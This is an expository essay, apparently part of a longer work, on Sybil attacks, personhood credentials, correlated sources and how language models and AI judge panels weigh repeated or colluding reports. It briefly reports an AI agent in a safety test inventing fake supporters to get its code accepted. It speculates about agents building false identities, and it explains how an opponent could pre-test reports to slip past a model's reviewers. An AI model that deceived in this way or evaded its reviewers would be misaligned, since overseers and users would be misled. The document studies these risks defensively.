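A cost can still discourage attackers who want to make money. In earlier work, Levine and colleagues found that a recurring fee for each identity deters them better than a one-time fee, because for many applications the cost of an attack then grows with the number of identities in the system. They also warn that some attacks need very few identities. Two identities are enough to attack a user's anonymity in Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

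### Making newcomers pay their dues

When names are easy to create, people can also use them one after another. Someone who has cheated under one name can drop it and return as a stranger. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this harms a community.

In their model, random pairs of people meet in each round and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, people can punish a cheat the next time they meet, and everyone does best by cooperating. If people can change names freely, a cheat can gain 2 and then return under a new name with a clean record.

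The remedy is for established members to cheat newcomers often enough that a cheat who returns under a new name loses as much as they could gain by the change. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because members can't tell them from returning cheats. When one member in ten leaves after each round, and the community is large and rarely makes mistakes, established members need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. The community as a whole then gets about 95% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes.

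An explicit entry fee would let members trust newcomers at once, but it works badly when some people are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Cheating gains a member one extra point, so a fee that deters the rich must be worth at least one point to them. The same fee is worth at least 100 points to the poor, who can expect to gain only about ten in total, so it keeps all of them out.

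All of this assumes that newcomers want what the community offers. An intelligence service that places false reporters with a sponsor wants to deceive that sponsor, and may accept months of accurate, badly paid reporting as a routine part of the operation. Yu et al. make the same objection to systems that judge members by their past behaviour, and add that the damage from a late attack is typically much larger than the attacker's earlier contribution.

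### Reputation rules that an attacker can copy

Reputation systems try to limit the influence of false identities by looking at who trusts whom. Google's PageRank, for instance, scores a web page by the links it receives, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. False identities can recommend each other, so the question is whether a better rule could ignore them.

Levine and colleagues describe a proof by Cheng and Friedman that a large class of reputation rules can't prevent Sybil attacks. These rules are symmetric, meaning that a member's reputation depends only on the pattern of links and not on which particular members are in it. If a network has 100 members, an attacker can invent 100 more and link them to each other in the same pattern. The copy of the most trusted member then has the same reputation as the original, so the attacker controls an identity at least as reputable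 as anyone's.

The attacker can't copy a member whom the reader already trusts for some other reason. An asymmetric rule spreads trust outward from such members, so a detached copy of the network receives none. The attacker has to win the trust of real members first, which takes effort, and honest newcomers have to do the same.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, object that Cheng and Friedman set a very strict standard, under which a system fails if anyone can improve their ranking at all by inventing identities. They ask instead how much the attacker gains. They model a person who clicks links at random and, about once every seven clicks, jumps to a new starting page. A page's reputation is the chance that this person reaches it before the first jump. A page can't improve this score by changing its own links, whereas under PageRank two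 pages that link only to each other can often multiply their scores by three or four.

Invented pages can help their owner only as starting points for the random clicker. If the clicker is equally likely to start from any page, an attacker with enough invented pages can drive everyone else's reputation to almost zero, but if it always starts from a fixed set of trusted pages, inventing more pages gains the attacker nothing. A sponsor could use this method only if it already trusted some people for reasons other than the links.

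### Looking for false accounts in a network of friends

An attacker can invent a million identities, but getting real people to trust them takes effort. Yu et al. built SybilGuard on this idea, and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons et al.) later improved on it. Both methods use a network in which each link represents real-world trust between two people. Invented identities can have any number of links to one another, but they can reach the rest of the network only through attack edges, Yu et al.'s term for links between invented identities and honest people.

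In SybilGuard, each member fixes in advance where to forward routes from each neighbour, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from there. To test a stranger, a member sends out a route and checks whether it meets one the stranger has registered. In a well-connected network, the routes of two honest people almost always meet.

The routes of invented people can reach the honest part of the network only across an attack edge. If there is only one such edge, all their routes merge when they cross it and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each distinct route can register one identity, so the number of false identities accepted depends on the length of the routes and the number of attack edges, and doesn't rise when the attacker invents more people.

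In a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 false identities for each attack edge, so an attacker needed only about 500 edges to outnumber the honest members. With more than about 15,000 edges, it set no limit on false identities. SybilLimit accepted about ten false identities per edge, so an attacker needed nearly 100,000 edges to outnumber the honest members.

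Both methods assume that the honest network is fast mixing, meaning that after a small number of random steps from friend to friend, where a walk ends barely depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer scientists' papers. In networks of up to nearly a million members, 10 to 20 steps were enough.

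A secret organisation would probably fail this test. In the ring of ten cells described earlier, each cell reaches the others only through two go-betweens. A loyal cell has many links between its own members and few to outsiders, which is the pattern these methods use to identify a group of invented people.

### Whether false accounts cluster together

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) checks the assumption about attack edges on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. It examines 667,723 false accounts that Renren had banned, most of which existed to spread advertising.

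Only 20% of the false accounts had a link to another false account, though nearly all would have if they clustered as these methods assume. Those linked accounts formed 7,094 separate groups, each with more links to real users than among its own members. The largest group contained 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among them and about 9.8 million to real users. Yang and colleagues concluded that none of the existing methods would have found any of these groups.

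The few links between false accounts seem to have been accidental. Yang and colleagues looked at 1,000 accounts from the largest group and found links to other false accounts scattered at random through each account's history. Someone building a cluster on purpose would have made those links first. The attackers used software that looked for popular users, who are more willing to accept strangers, and some of those popular users were themselves false.

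Real users accepted only 26% of friend requests from false accounts, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. But the false accounts sent so many requests that they still gained plenty of connections.

This is strong evidence against using online friendship as a sign of trust, but weaker evidence against SybilLimit, which requires a much closer relationship than accepting a friend request from an attractive stranger implies. But few people would bother to record such relationships. Levine and colleagues note that SybilGuard's members have to exchange keys outside the system, which is more than most social networks require.

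Renren had better results from watching how accounts behaved. A simple detector looked at how often accounts sent friend requests, how many people accepted, and whether an account's friends knew each other. In a test, it caught 98.7% of false accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real ones. It led to about 100,000 bans in six months. These accounts were detectable because they belonged to advertisers, who need to reach many people quickly, whereas a false reporter who needs to deceive only one sponsor has no reason to send 20 friend requests an hour.

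### How cheaply AI can keep up false identities

False accounts were cheap long before modern AI. Yang and colleagues found programs for creating and managing them on Renren, one of which cost $37. But holding conversations and keeping up a consistent character was expensive because it required human labour. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that this labour had limited both the number and the quality of false identities.

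AI can now do much of that work. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that many people struggled to tell whether they were exchanging text with a person or a machine. AI could already produce photographs and videos of people who did not exist, imitate someone on a video call, and create a convincing picture of an applicant holding a driving licence. These abilities were getting cheaper, and freely available models made misuse harder to monitor. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) says that anyone can now make persuasive fake audio and video "at negligible cost". The paper assumes this in its argument for regulation and does not measure it. A convincing video is also easier to make than a character who stays consistent for a year.

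Adler and colleagues also imagined AI agents patiently building up several false identities to infiltrate open-source software projects, though they called this speculative. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test did something similar on a small scale. Its invented supporters failed to get its code accepted, so the incident doesn't show that such identities would deceive a careful person for long.

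In Douceur's terms, AI raises ρ, the attacker's resources relative to those of the weakest honest member. If the scarce resource is time to write reports, one person with a capable AI system may match hundreds of people without one. Tests meant to admit only humans are also failing. Yu and colleagues had already noted that an attacker could repost CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, on another website and let its visitors solve them. By 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, AI could solve CAPTCHAs itself.

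An invented reporter can't inspect a guarded building, but an opponent who posted the guards can supply the facts about it. AI can then turn those facts into seven accounts, each in a different style, with photographs.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials to distinguish people from machines without revealing who the people are. Each credential is a digital certificate showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. Getting one requires an offline step, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. Cryptography then protects the credential from forgery. The scheme assumes that AI can neither pass for a human in the physical world nor break the best cryptography.

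To use the credential, the holder sends a website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym. The website can therefore limit each credential to one account, and a banned person can't use the same credential to return. But neither the websites nor the issuer can connect a person's pseudonyms on different sites, even if they work together.

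Friedman and Resnick had described much of this in 2001. They compared the scheme to sealing a letter and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope. An intermediary checks that the sender has not applied before, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper transfers the signature to the letter, which the intermediary never sees. The sender can then show the signed letter to others under a new name. Friedman and Resnick admit that the intermediary could still guess who was behind a new name by watching when it first appeared.

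The limit is one credential per person per issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation has too much power and people can choose one they trust. If a website accepted five issuers and did nothing else to prevent duplicates, one person could appear on it five times. By Douceur's rule, a system that tolerates one third of its identities being false could then tolerate only one fifteenth of its people being corrupt, though this is still far better than having no limit.

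People can also sell, lend or lose a credential. Adler and colleagues therefore require credentials to expire, or holders to prove regularly that they still have them. This makes it harder to maintain a large collection of other people's credentials. It does little to stop someone from keeping a credential and renting out its use, because the rightful holder can appear at every check.

Adler and colleagues pointed to some related systems that already existed in 2024, including British Columbia's Person Credential. Much of the discussion in 2025 and 2026 has still been about whether to adopt such schemes and on what terms. *Tiered Anonymity* argues that governments should require social media platforms to limit anonymity because influential accounts face too little accountability. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines whether verified pseudonyms could reduce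 abuse by people who can now easily abandon a damaged reputation. Both papers concern how people behave on public platforms, where the main danger is a very large number of false accounts.

### Real people who answer to one party

Even if a credential system works perfectly and a sponsor confirms that its seven names belong to seven people, knowing n doesn't help the sponsor determine f, the number who might lie. A credential can prove that two accounts belong to different people, but it can't rule out that someone controls both of them.

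This matters little for most online fraud, because a criminal who wants 10,000 accounts would have to find 10,000 willing people, which costs far more than writing a program. But an opponent who wants a majority among seven reporters needs only four. A police force or intelligence service can easily assign four officers, each with a real face and a genuine credential. It could also use four of the sponsor's operatives whom it has arrested.

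If the opponent is a government, it may even control the credential issuer. Adler and colleagues suggest that states could give a credential to everyone who has a tax number. A state could issue these honestly to ordinary citizens but make exceptions for its own intelligence service, so the sponsor would have to trust credentials issued by its opponent.

SybilLimit counts an honest member as a false identity once the attacker has taken them over. That is the right way to count, but it doesn't help find the person. A newly invented identity has to win friends one at a time, whereas an operative whom the opponent has turned already has some. If the operative has ten loyal friends in the network, the opponent gains ten attack edges at once.

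Ford proposes giving everyone at a pseudonym party a moment of enforced privacy, to protect them from threats and bribes when they later vote. This might help an operative who is cooperating with the police out of fear and wants a way out, but it wouldn't affect a police officer who volunteered for the job, because the officer isn't trying to escape.

The controlling party can also be an AI assistant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a person who hands over more and more decisions to an AI assistant and ends up passively approving its plans. Several people could do this with the same assistant, and each would still qualify for a credential. If a sponsor asked them whether the building had guards, the sponsor would receive one assistant's answer, approved by several real people.

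A reliable credential would have exposed fictional reporters, such as the sub-agents whom the double agent Garbo invented during the Second World War, but not real people who sent whatever their controller gave them. Four such people can do all the harm that four invented ones could, and they can also meet the sponsor in person if asked.

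## What agreement is worth when sources are not independent

Seven reporters who are real, separate people may still all have asked the same doorman, or may all answer to the same police officer. Their seven reports may then contain no more information than one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting agreement goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question, and each member is right more than half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each reporter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time in a group of three and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 25.

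Reporters are independent here if, once the truth is fixed, one reporter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make one. Good independent reporters still agree often, because they are looking at the same building. The theorem therefore allows for agreement caused by the truth, but not for agreement with any other cause, such as a shared doorman, the same fog or a common controller.

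People knew long before Condorcet that corroboration needs independent sources. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) describes how Muslim scholars judged hadith, the sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. They recorded the chain of people who had passed on each saying and graded the chain by its weakest member. A second chain could raise the grade only if it was independent of the first. Raja adapts these rules to AI systems that pass information to one another, but excludes collusion between them.

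### The effective number of sources

Most real reporters fall somewhere between fully independent and perfect copies of each other. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reporters always err together. Suppose two reporters are each wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.391. When one is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong is about 51%, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

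The effective number of sources is how many independent sources would carry as much information as a given set of dependent ones. For k sources, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula is based on how much errors cancel when we average them. If each error has variance s², the average of m independent errors has variance s²/m. The average of k errors with pairwise correlation ρ has variance s²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, which is larger than s²/k when ρ is positive because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The effective number is the m that makes the two variances equal.

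Nine sources with a correlation of ρ = 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8ρ), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more equally correlated sources barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

| Correlation between errors | 3 sources | 9 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
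| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For yes-or-no reports the formula is only a rough guide. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for three reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. If all three agree and their correlation is 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At a correlation of 0.6 they are worth 1.27. Counting the three as one report therefore understates the evidence, but by much less than counting them as three overstates it.

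The same average correlation can also come from different patterns of dependence, and the majority can be much less reliable under one pattern than another. Suppose that nine operatives report, and that five of them repeat what one doorman told them. The doorman and the other four operatives are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. Ten of the 36 possible pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the other 26 have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.28. The five always form a majority, so the majority is wrong whenever the doorman is, which is 20% of the time. Suppose instead that all nine repeat the doorman on 28% of nights, and that on other nights they each investigate independently and are right 80% of the time. The average correlation is the same, but the majority is wrong only about 7% of the time.

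### When one opponent may control everyone

Correlation is a poor way to describe double agents who tell the truth until a lie matters, because their past reports would contain hardly any shared errors. The sponsor can instead assign a probability to its suspicion and use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe given the reports.

Suppose that k reporters all say the building has no guards. If they are independent, each is right with probability 0.8. But there is also a 5% chance that one opponent controls all of them and makes them assert whatever is false. The chance that all k say "no" is then:

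- 0.95 × 0.8^k if the building has no guards, because they must be independent and all be right
- 0.95 × 0.2^k + 0.05 if it has guards, because they may be independent and all be wrong, or the opponent may control them

The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second. The sponsor multiplies its earlier odds that the building is empty by this ratio to get its new odds.

| Reporters who all say "no" | Likelihood ratio if surely independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of control | Confidence, starting from even odds | Chance that an opponent controls them |
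|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 76% | 5% |
| 3 | 64 | 8.4 | 89% | 9% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.2 | 86% | 14% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 4.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 67% | 33% |
| 14 | about 268 million | 0.8 | 46% | 54% |

The first few reports help because they make an honest mistake unlikely. The chance that three independent people all miss the guards is less than 1%. After that, nearly all the remaining risk is the 5% chance of control, which further agreement doesn't reduce. But each new report makes honest unanimity rarer. Ten independent people who are each right 80% of the time will all be right only about 11% of the time, while ten people controlled by one opponent will always agree, so unanimity becomes evidence of control. If fourteen people all say there are no guards, the sponsor should think it slightly more likely than not that there are some.

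This result depends on the reporters being fairly inaccurate. If each were right 99% of the time, the sponsor would expect ten honest reporters to agree, and their unanimity would have a likelihood ratio of about 17 instead of 2. The result also depends on the possibility that the opponent controls all ten. If the sponsor knew that the opponent could control at most four, unanimity would have to include six independent reports, and the ratio would be about 31,000. Agreement among a few reporters whom the opponent certainly cannot control is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among any number it might control.

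Dissent among reporters is evidence that nobody controls them only if an opponent wouldn't fake it. The opponent in this example never lets anyone disagree, so if nine of the ten said "no" and one said "yes", the likelihood ratio would jump to 65,536. But a real opponent can easily tell one or two of its people to dissent. If its reporters contradict the false story as often as honest people would contradict the truth, the sponsor can't detect control from the pattern of answers, and the likelihood ratio never rises above 0.95/0.05, or 19, however many people report. A sponsor who started at even odds can then become at most 95% confident in the answer, which is how confident it was from the start that nobody controlled its reporters.

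### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar effect without an opponent. In one example, witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a police line-up. A witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% if not. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is badly biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

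If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

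A biased line-up produces the same answer whatever the truth is, so a long run of agreement eventually returns confidence to its starting level. An opponent who always makes reporters assert the falsehood does more damage, because enough agreement leads the sponsor to conclude that the reporters' answer is more likely than not to be false.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, called the conclusions mostly reasonable but somewhat exaggerated. It objected in particular to a news report's claim that adding unanimous witnesses eventually makes the verdict no better than a guess, and suggested that this claim came from an independence assumption.

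The objection has some force. Gunn and colleagues assume that witnesses at a fair line-up are independent and that a line-up is either completely fair or equally biased for every witness. They also consider a milder failure, in which a faulty test still gives slightly different results depending on the truth. As the test is repeated, confidence falls for a while but eventually climbs back towards certainty, because even a weak test settles the matter if repeated often enough. The fall is permanent only if the failure removes all the information or reverses it, as an opponent who controls every reporter can do.

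### How language models weigh repeated reports

An AI that relied on human operatives would have to judge for itself how much their agreement is worth. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales tested whether language models treat copies of a news report as separate confirmations. Copying is common in real news. Their software found that 18.9% of 200,000 articles nearly matched an article from another outlet, and the true share is probably higher.

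The researchers made false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports. They then asked four models whether each claim was true. The models were Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
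|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a false claim was not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. The problem is how much the small models' acceptance rose between the first two columns. Two more copies of a report add no evidence, but they raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 90%. Telling the small models that the copies came from one wire story made no significant difference.

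Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It had accepted 64% of the claims when given a single report. Three copies of one report should be worth about the same, but with the note it accepted none of them, and it rejected true claims as well. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources. A note on three differently worded reports, saying that they were rewrites of one story, cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%. An opponent who could attach such a note to honest reports might discredit them without forging anything. But a false note saying that copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance by any of the four models.

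More copies were not always more persuasive. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted ten copies less often than three, at 44% and 50%. When three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted them less often than when they carried the names of invented outlets. This looks like the suspicion that Gunn and colleagues recommend, but the experiment doesn't establish why it happened.

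Newer models can do much better if they are told how the reports depend on each other. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated exactly how reliable and how correlated they were. In some cases the errors in a source's three reports were independent, so all six reports were useful. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in these cases. When told to count each source only once, both did so in all 744 cases, and their estimates got worse because they ignored four useful reports.

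The same instruction helped a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports from each source were exact copies, and hurt it when they were independent. So no single rule about counting sources is safe for every model and every set of reports. These models were also told how correlated their sources were, but in practice nobody would tell a sponsor how correlated its operatives are.

Strong models differ widely in whether they consider the independence of sources when the prompt doesn't tell them how to use that information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 scenarios with conflicting reports and varied one feature at a time. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but shifted those of GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied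 on track records instead, switching sides every time two conflicting sources swapped their histories of accuracy. That policy would serve a sponsor badly against double agents who have built excellent records by telling the truth.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models generally prefer more credible sources, but that repeating a claim can reverse this preference. Prompting alone did not sufficiently fix the problem. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, taught models to ignore repetition.

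### What the reader already believes

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what happens when a model already has some idea of the answer. In more than ten million trials, they gave twelve openly available models suggested answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and science.

In their arithmetic tests, the models largely discounted a message that repeated the previous one word for word. A different message with the same answer did influence them, but less than the first had. Copies strongly influenced the small models that Metales and colleagues tested, but those copies appeared under the names of three different outlets. When all three came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims, and phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 62%. Repetition seems to persuade these models mainly when it appears to come from several sources, which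 an opponent with several doubled operatives can easily arrange.

Kawada and Kellis also found that an answer's apparent source affected whether models adopted it. In arithmetic, all nine models tested were more likely to adopt a wrong answer that seemed to come from a software tool than one stated by a user. A user could get some of the same effect by writing "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", which typically raised adoption of the wrong answer by about 18 percentage points.

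The model receives only text in both cases, so anyone who can write that text can claim any origin for it. Kawada and Kellis point out that cryptography can prove where a message came from if something outside the text checks it. But like the generals' signatures, such proof doesn't expose a doubled operative, who has a genuine key.

The most persuasive errors were those a model already tended to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers about equally far from the truth. An opponent who knows which model a sponsor uses could test several false stories on its own copy and send the one the model accepts most often. If every doubled operative sends that story, the model's bias toward it adds to their apparent agreement.

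### Removing copies does not remove collusion

Metales and colleagues tried to solve the problem of copies by filtering the reports before they reached the model. Their software grouped reports that seemed to derive from one another and passed on only the earliest from each group.

Comparing the wording caught most lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. A second test therefore looks for names, places, dates and numbers that the earlier report doesn't contain. Someone who has investigated an event independently usually mentions some, whereas a rewrite mostly repeats the old ones. This test caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of the cases in which human journalists had worked from the same source, because the journalists usually added details of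 their own.

To test the whole system, they inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles and had phi4 judge them.

| How the false claim spread | Accepted without the filter | Accepted with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that collude without copying | 62% | 61% |

The result for plain copies looks somewhat better than it should, because the same software chose the copied articles used in the test. The results for rewrites don't have this problem.

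Filtering also removed some support for true claims. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points, from about half. For Llama 3.2, which relies more on the number of reports, the share fell by ten points to 24%. A sponsor who filters out dependent reports will similarly miss some true warnings that arrived through only one independent route.

The filter gave no protection against collusion, because two sources who agree on a lie and write separate accounts leave no copied text or shared list of details. A simple rule of accepting any claim with two separate origins let through 99% of these lies. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at evidence outside the articles, such as who owns the outlets and when they published, but they describe collusion as an open problem.

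Doubled operatives resemble colluding sources much more than news outlets that reprint a wire story. Each has a real life, a style of writing and a plausible reason to have passed the building. Their controller only has to give them a conclusion and let each supply the details. A filter for copied text would mostly catch careless opponents and lazy fabricators, along with some loyal operatives who talked to each other before reporting.

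### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Different language models share many of their mistakes. This limits the benefit of asking several models to judge the same piece of work, which developers often do in the hope that the errors will cancel out. An AI sponsor might check a suspicious report the same way, and the same limit would apply.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

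Shared errors make models unreliable judges of each other. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because their errors counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same ones. The inflation was greatest for models from the grading model's own family.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones.

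The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

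Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that divided people. But that doesn't explain why the models were so much alike, since the effective number for human annotators was 5.8 on the same questions.

Stronger models don't seem to be more independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

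Despite their higher correlation, a majority of the three stronger models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a majority of the ten small judges. But the correlation means that when one strong model makes a mistake, the others are unlikely to catch it. Hossain and colleagues also combined six strong models with five small ones. This roughly doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. However, the mixed panel was right slightly less often than the three strong models alone.

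They also warn that the average correlation can be misleading. If a small group of judges shares a weakness, the average may fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

### Asking copies of itself to review a report

Suppose an AI sponsor receives a report that seems suspicious and asks nine copies of itself whether to believe it. If the copies read the same text with the same instructions, and no randomness is involved, they will all give the same answer. Because their answers have a correlation of 1, the nine reviews provide no more evidence than a single review would.

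In practice the copies' answers usually involve some randomness, so the copies may notice different things, and asking several of them can correct a careless reading. It can't correct a mistake that comes from what the model has learned, because all the copies have learned the same thing. Retraining the model may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The correlation between their errors was still 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second judge to a panel raised its effective number by only 0.11.

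Similar models from other companies are better reviewers than exact copies, but may not be much better. If reviewers had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among strong models, no number of them would be worth more than 1.8 independent reviewers. If each missed 20% of false reports, a second reviewer would miss about 65% of those the first had missed.

These figures come from ordinary test questions, which were not chosen to fool the judges. An opponent who can test reports on the sponsor's model before sending them can discard every version the model flags as suspicious. Copies of the model will then tend to accept the reports the opponent sends, even if their errors on ordinary questions are only weakly correlated. This is an inference from how the models share errors, and none of these experiments tested an opponent who prepared reports this way.

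A correct review may also fail to change what the sponsor does. Kawada and Kellis asked models to solve logic puzzles after showing them an invalid solution. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked only to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle. The models in that study were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, but the result is a reason to test both whether reviewers give warnings and whether an AI sponsor acts on them.

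Reviewers who fail in different ways, such as humans or models trained on very different data, would help more. They can correct errors in how the sponsor reads the operatives' reports, but even perfect reviewers can't supply observations that the reports lack.

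## What a few trusted checks can recover

Once half of the reporters may be corrupt, a reader who has only their reports must guess whom to believe, but a single fact from another source can show who is telling the truth. A trusted check is an observation of the truth that does not pass through any reporter under suspicion. It might be a satellite photograph that the sponsor buys for itself, or an intercepted enemy message like those British intelligence used in the Second World War.

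Such checks are usually scarce, since a sponsor who could check everything would not need operatives. Their value depends on how much a few of them can recover.

### Narrowing the truth to a short list

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a reader who knows only that a fraction α of its data is honest. An opponent may have chosen the rest after seeing the honest part. If α is below one half, the reader cannot settle on one answer, but it can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

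Suppose 100 operatives each report on the same 40 buildings, and at least 30 of them are honest and see everything correctly, so α is 0.3. Those 30 all give the same account, so the reader can ignore any account with fewer than 30 supporters. A hundred people can form at most three separate groups of 30, so at most three accounts remain, and one of them is true. In general, the list has at most 1/α entries.

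If honest people make mistakes, the reader has to group accounts that are similar but not identical. Charikar and colleagues prove that, as long as honest reports don't scatter too widely around the truth, the list needs at most 1/((1 − ε)α) entries, rounded down, where ε is a small number that the reader chooses. With α at 0.3, that is still three entries for any ε below one sixth. Liars whose accounts are close to the honest ones can shift the result only slightly, and the reader can put accounts that are far away into a different group.

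A trusted check can then select from the list. Suppose that the three remaining accounts differ on three of the buildings:

| | Bank | Depot | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | guards | no guards | guards |
| Account B | guards | guards | no guards |
| Account C | no guards | guards | guards |

If a photograph shows no guards at the bank, only account C can be true. If it shows guards, the sponsor can tell whether A or B is true from a second photograph, of the depot. After at most two checks, the sponsor also knows the truth about the other 38 or 39 buildings. For a longer list of accounts that differ widely, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of checks to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. They use the term "semi-verified learning" for combining a little trusted data with a lot of untrusted data.

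The method is useless for a single yes-or-no question, because the list would contain both possible answers, "guards" and "no guards". It works when the same people report on many things, because the reader can check one of those things and learn whom to believe about the rest.

### How small the honest share can be

In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) showed that the honest share can be tiny if there are enough reporters. In their model, each reporter answers r yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a set of n. If r is ten and honest reporters never make mistakes, any honest share above 1 in 1,024 is enough.

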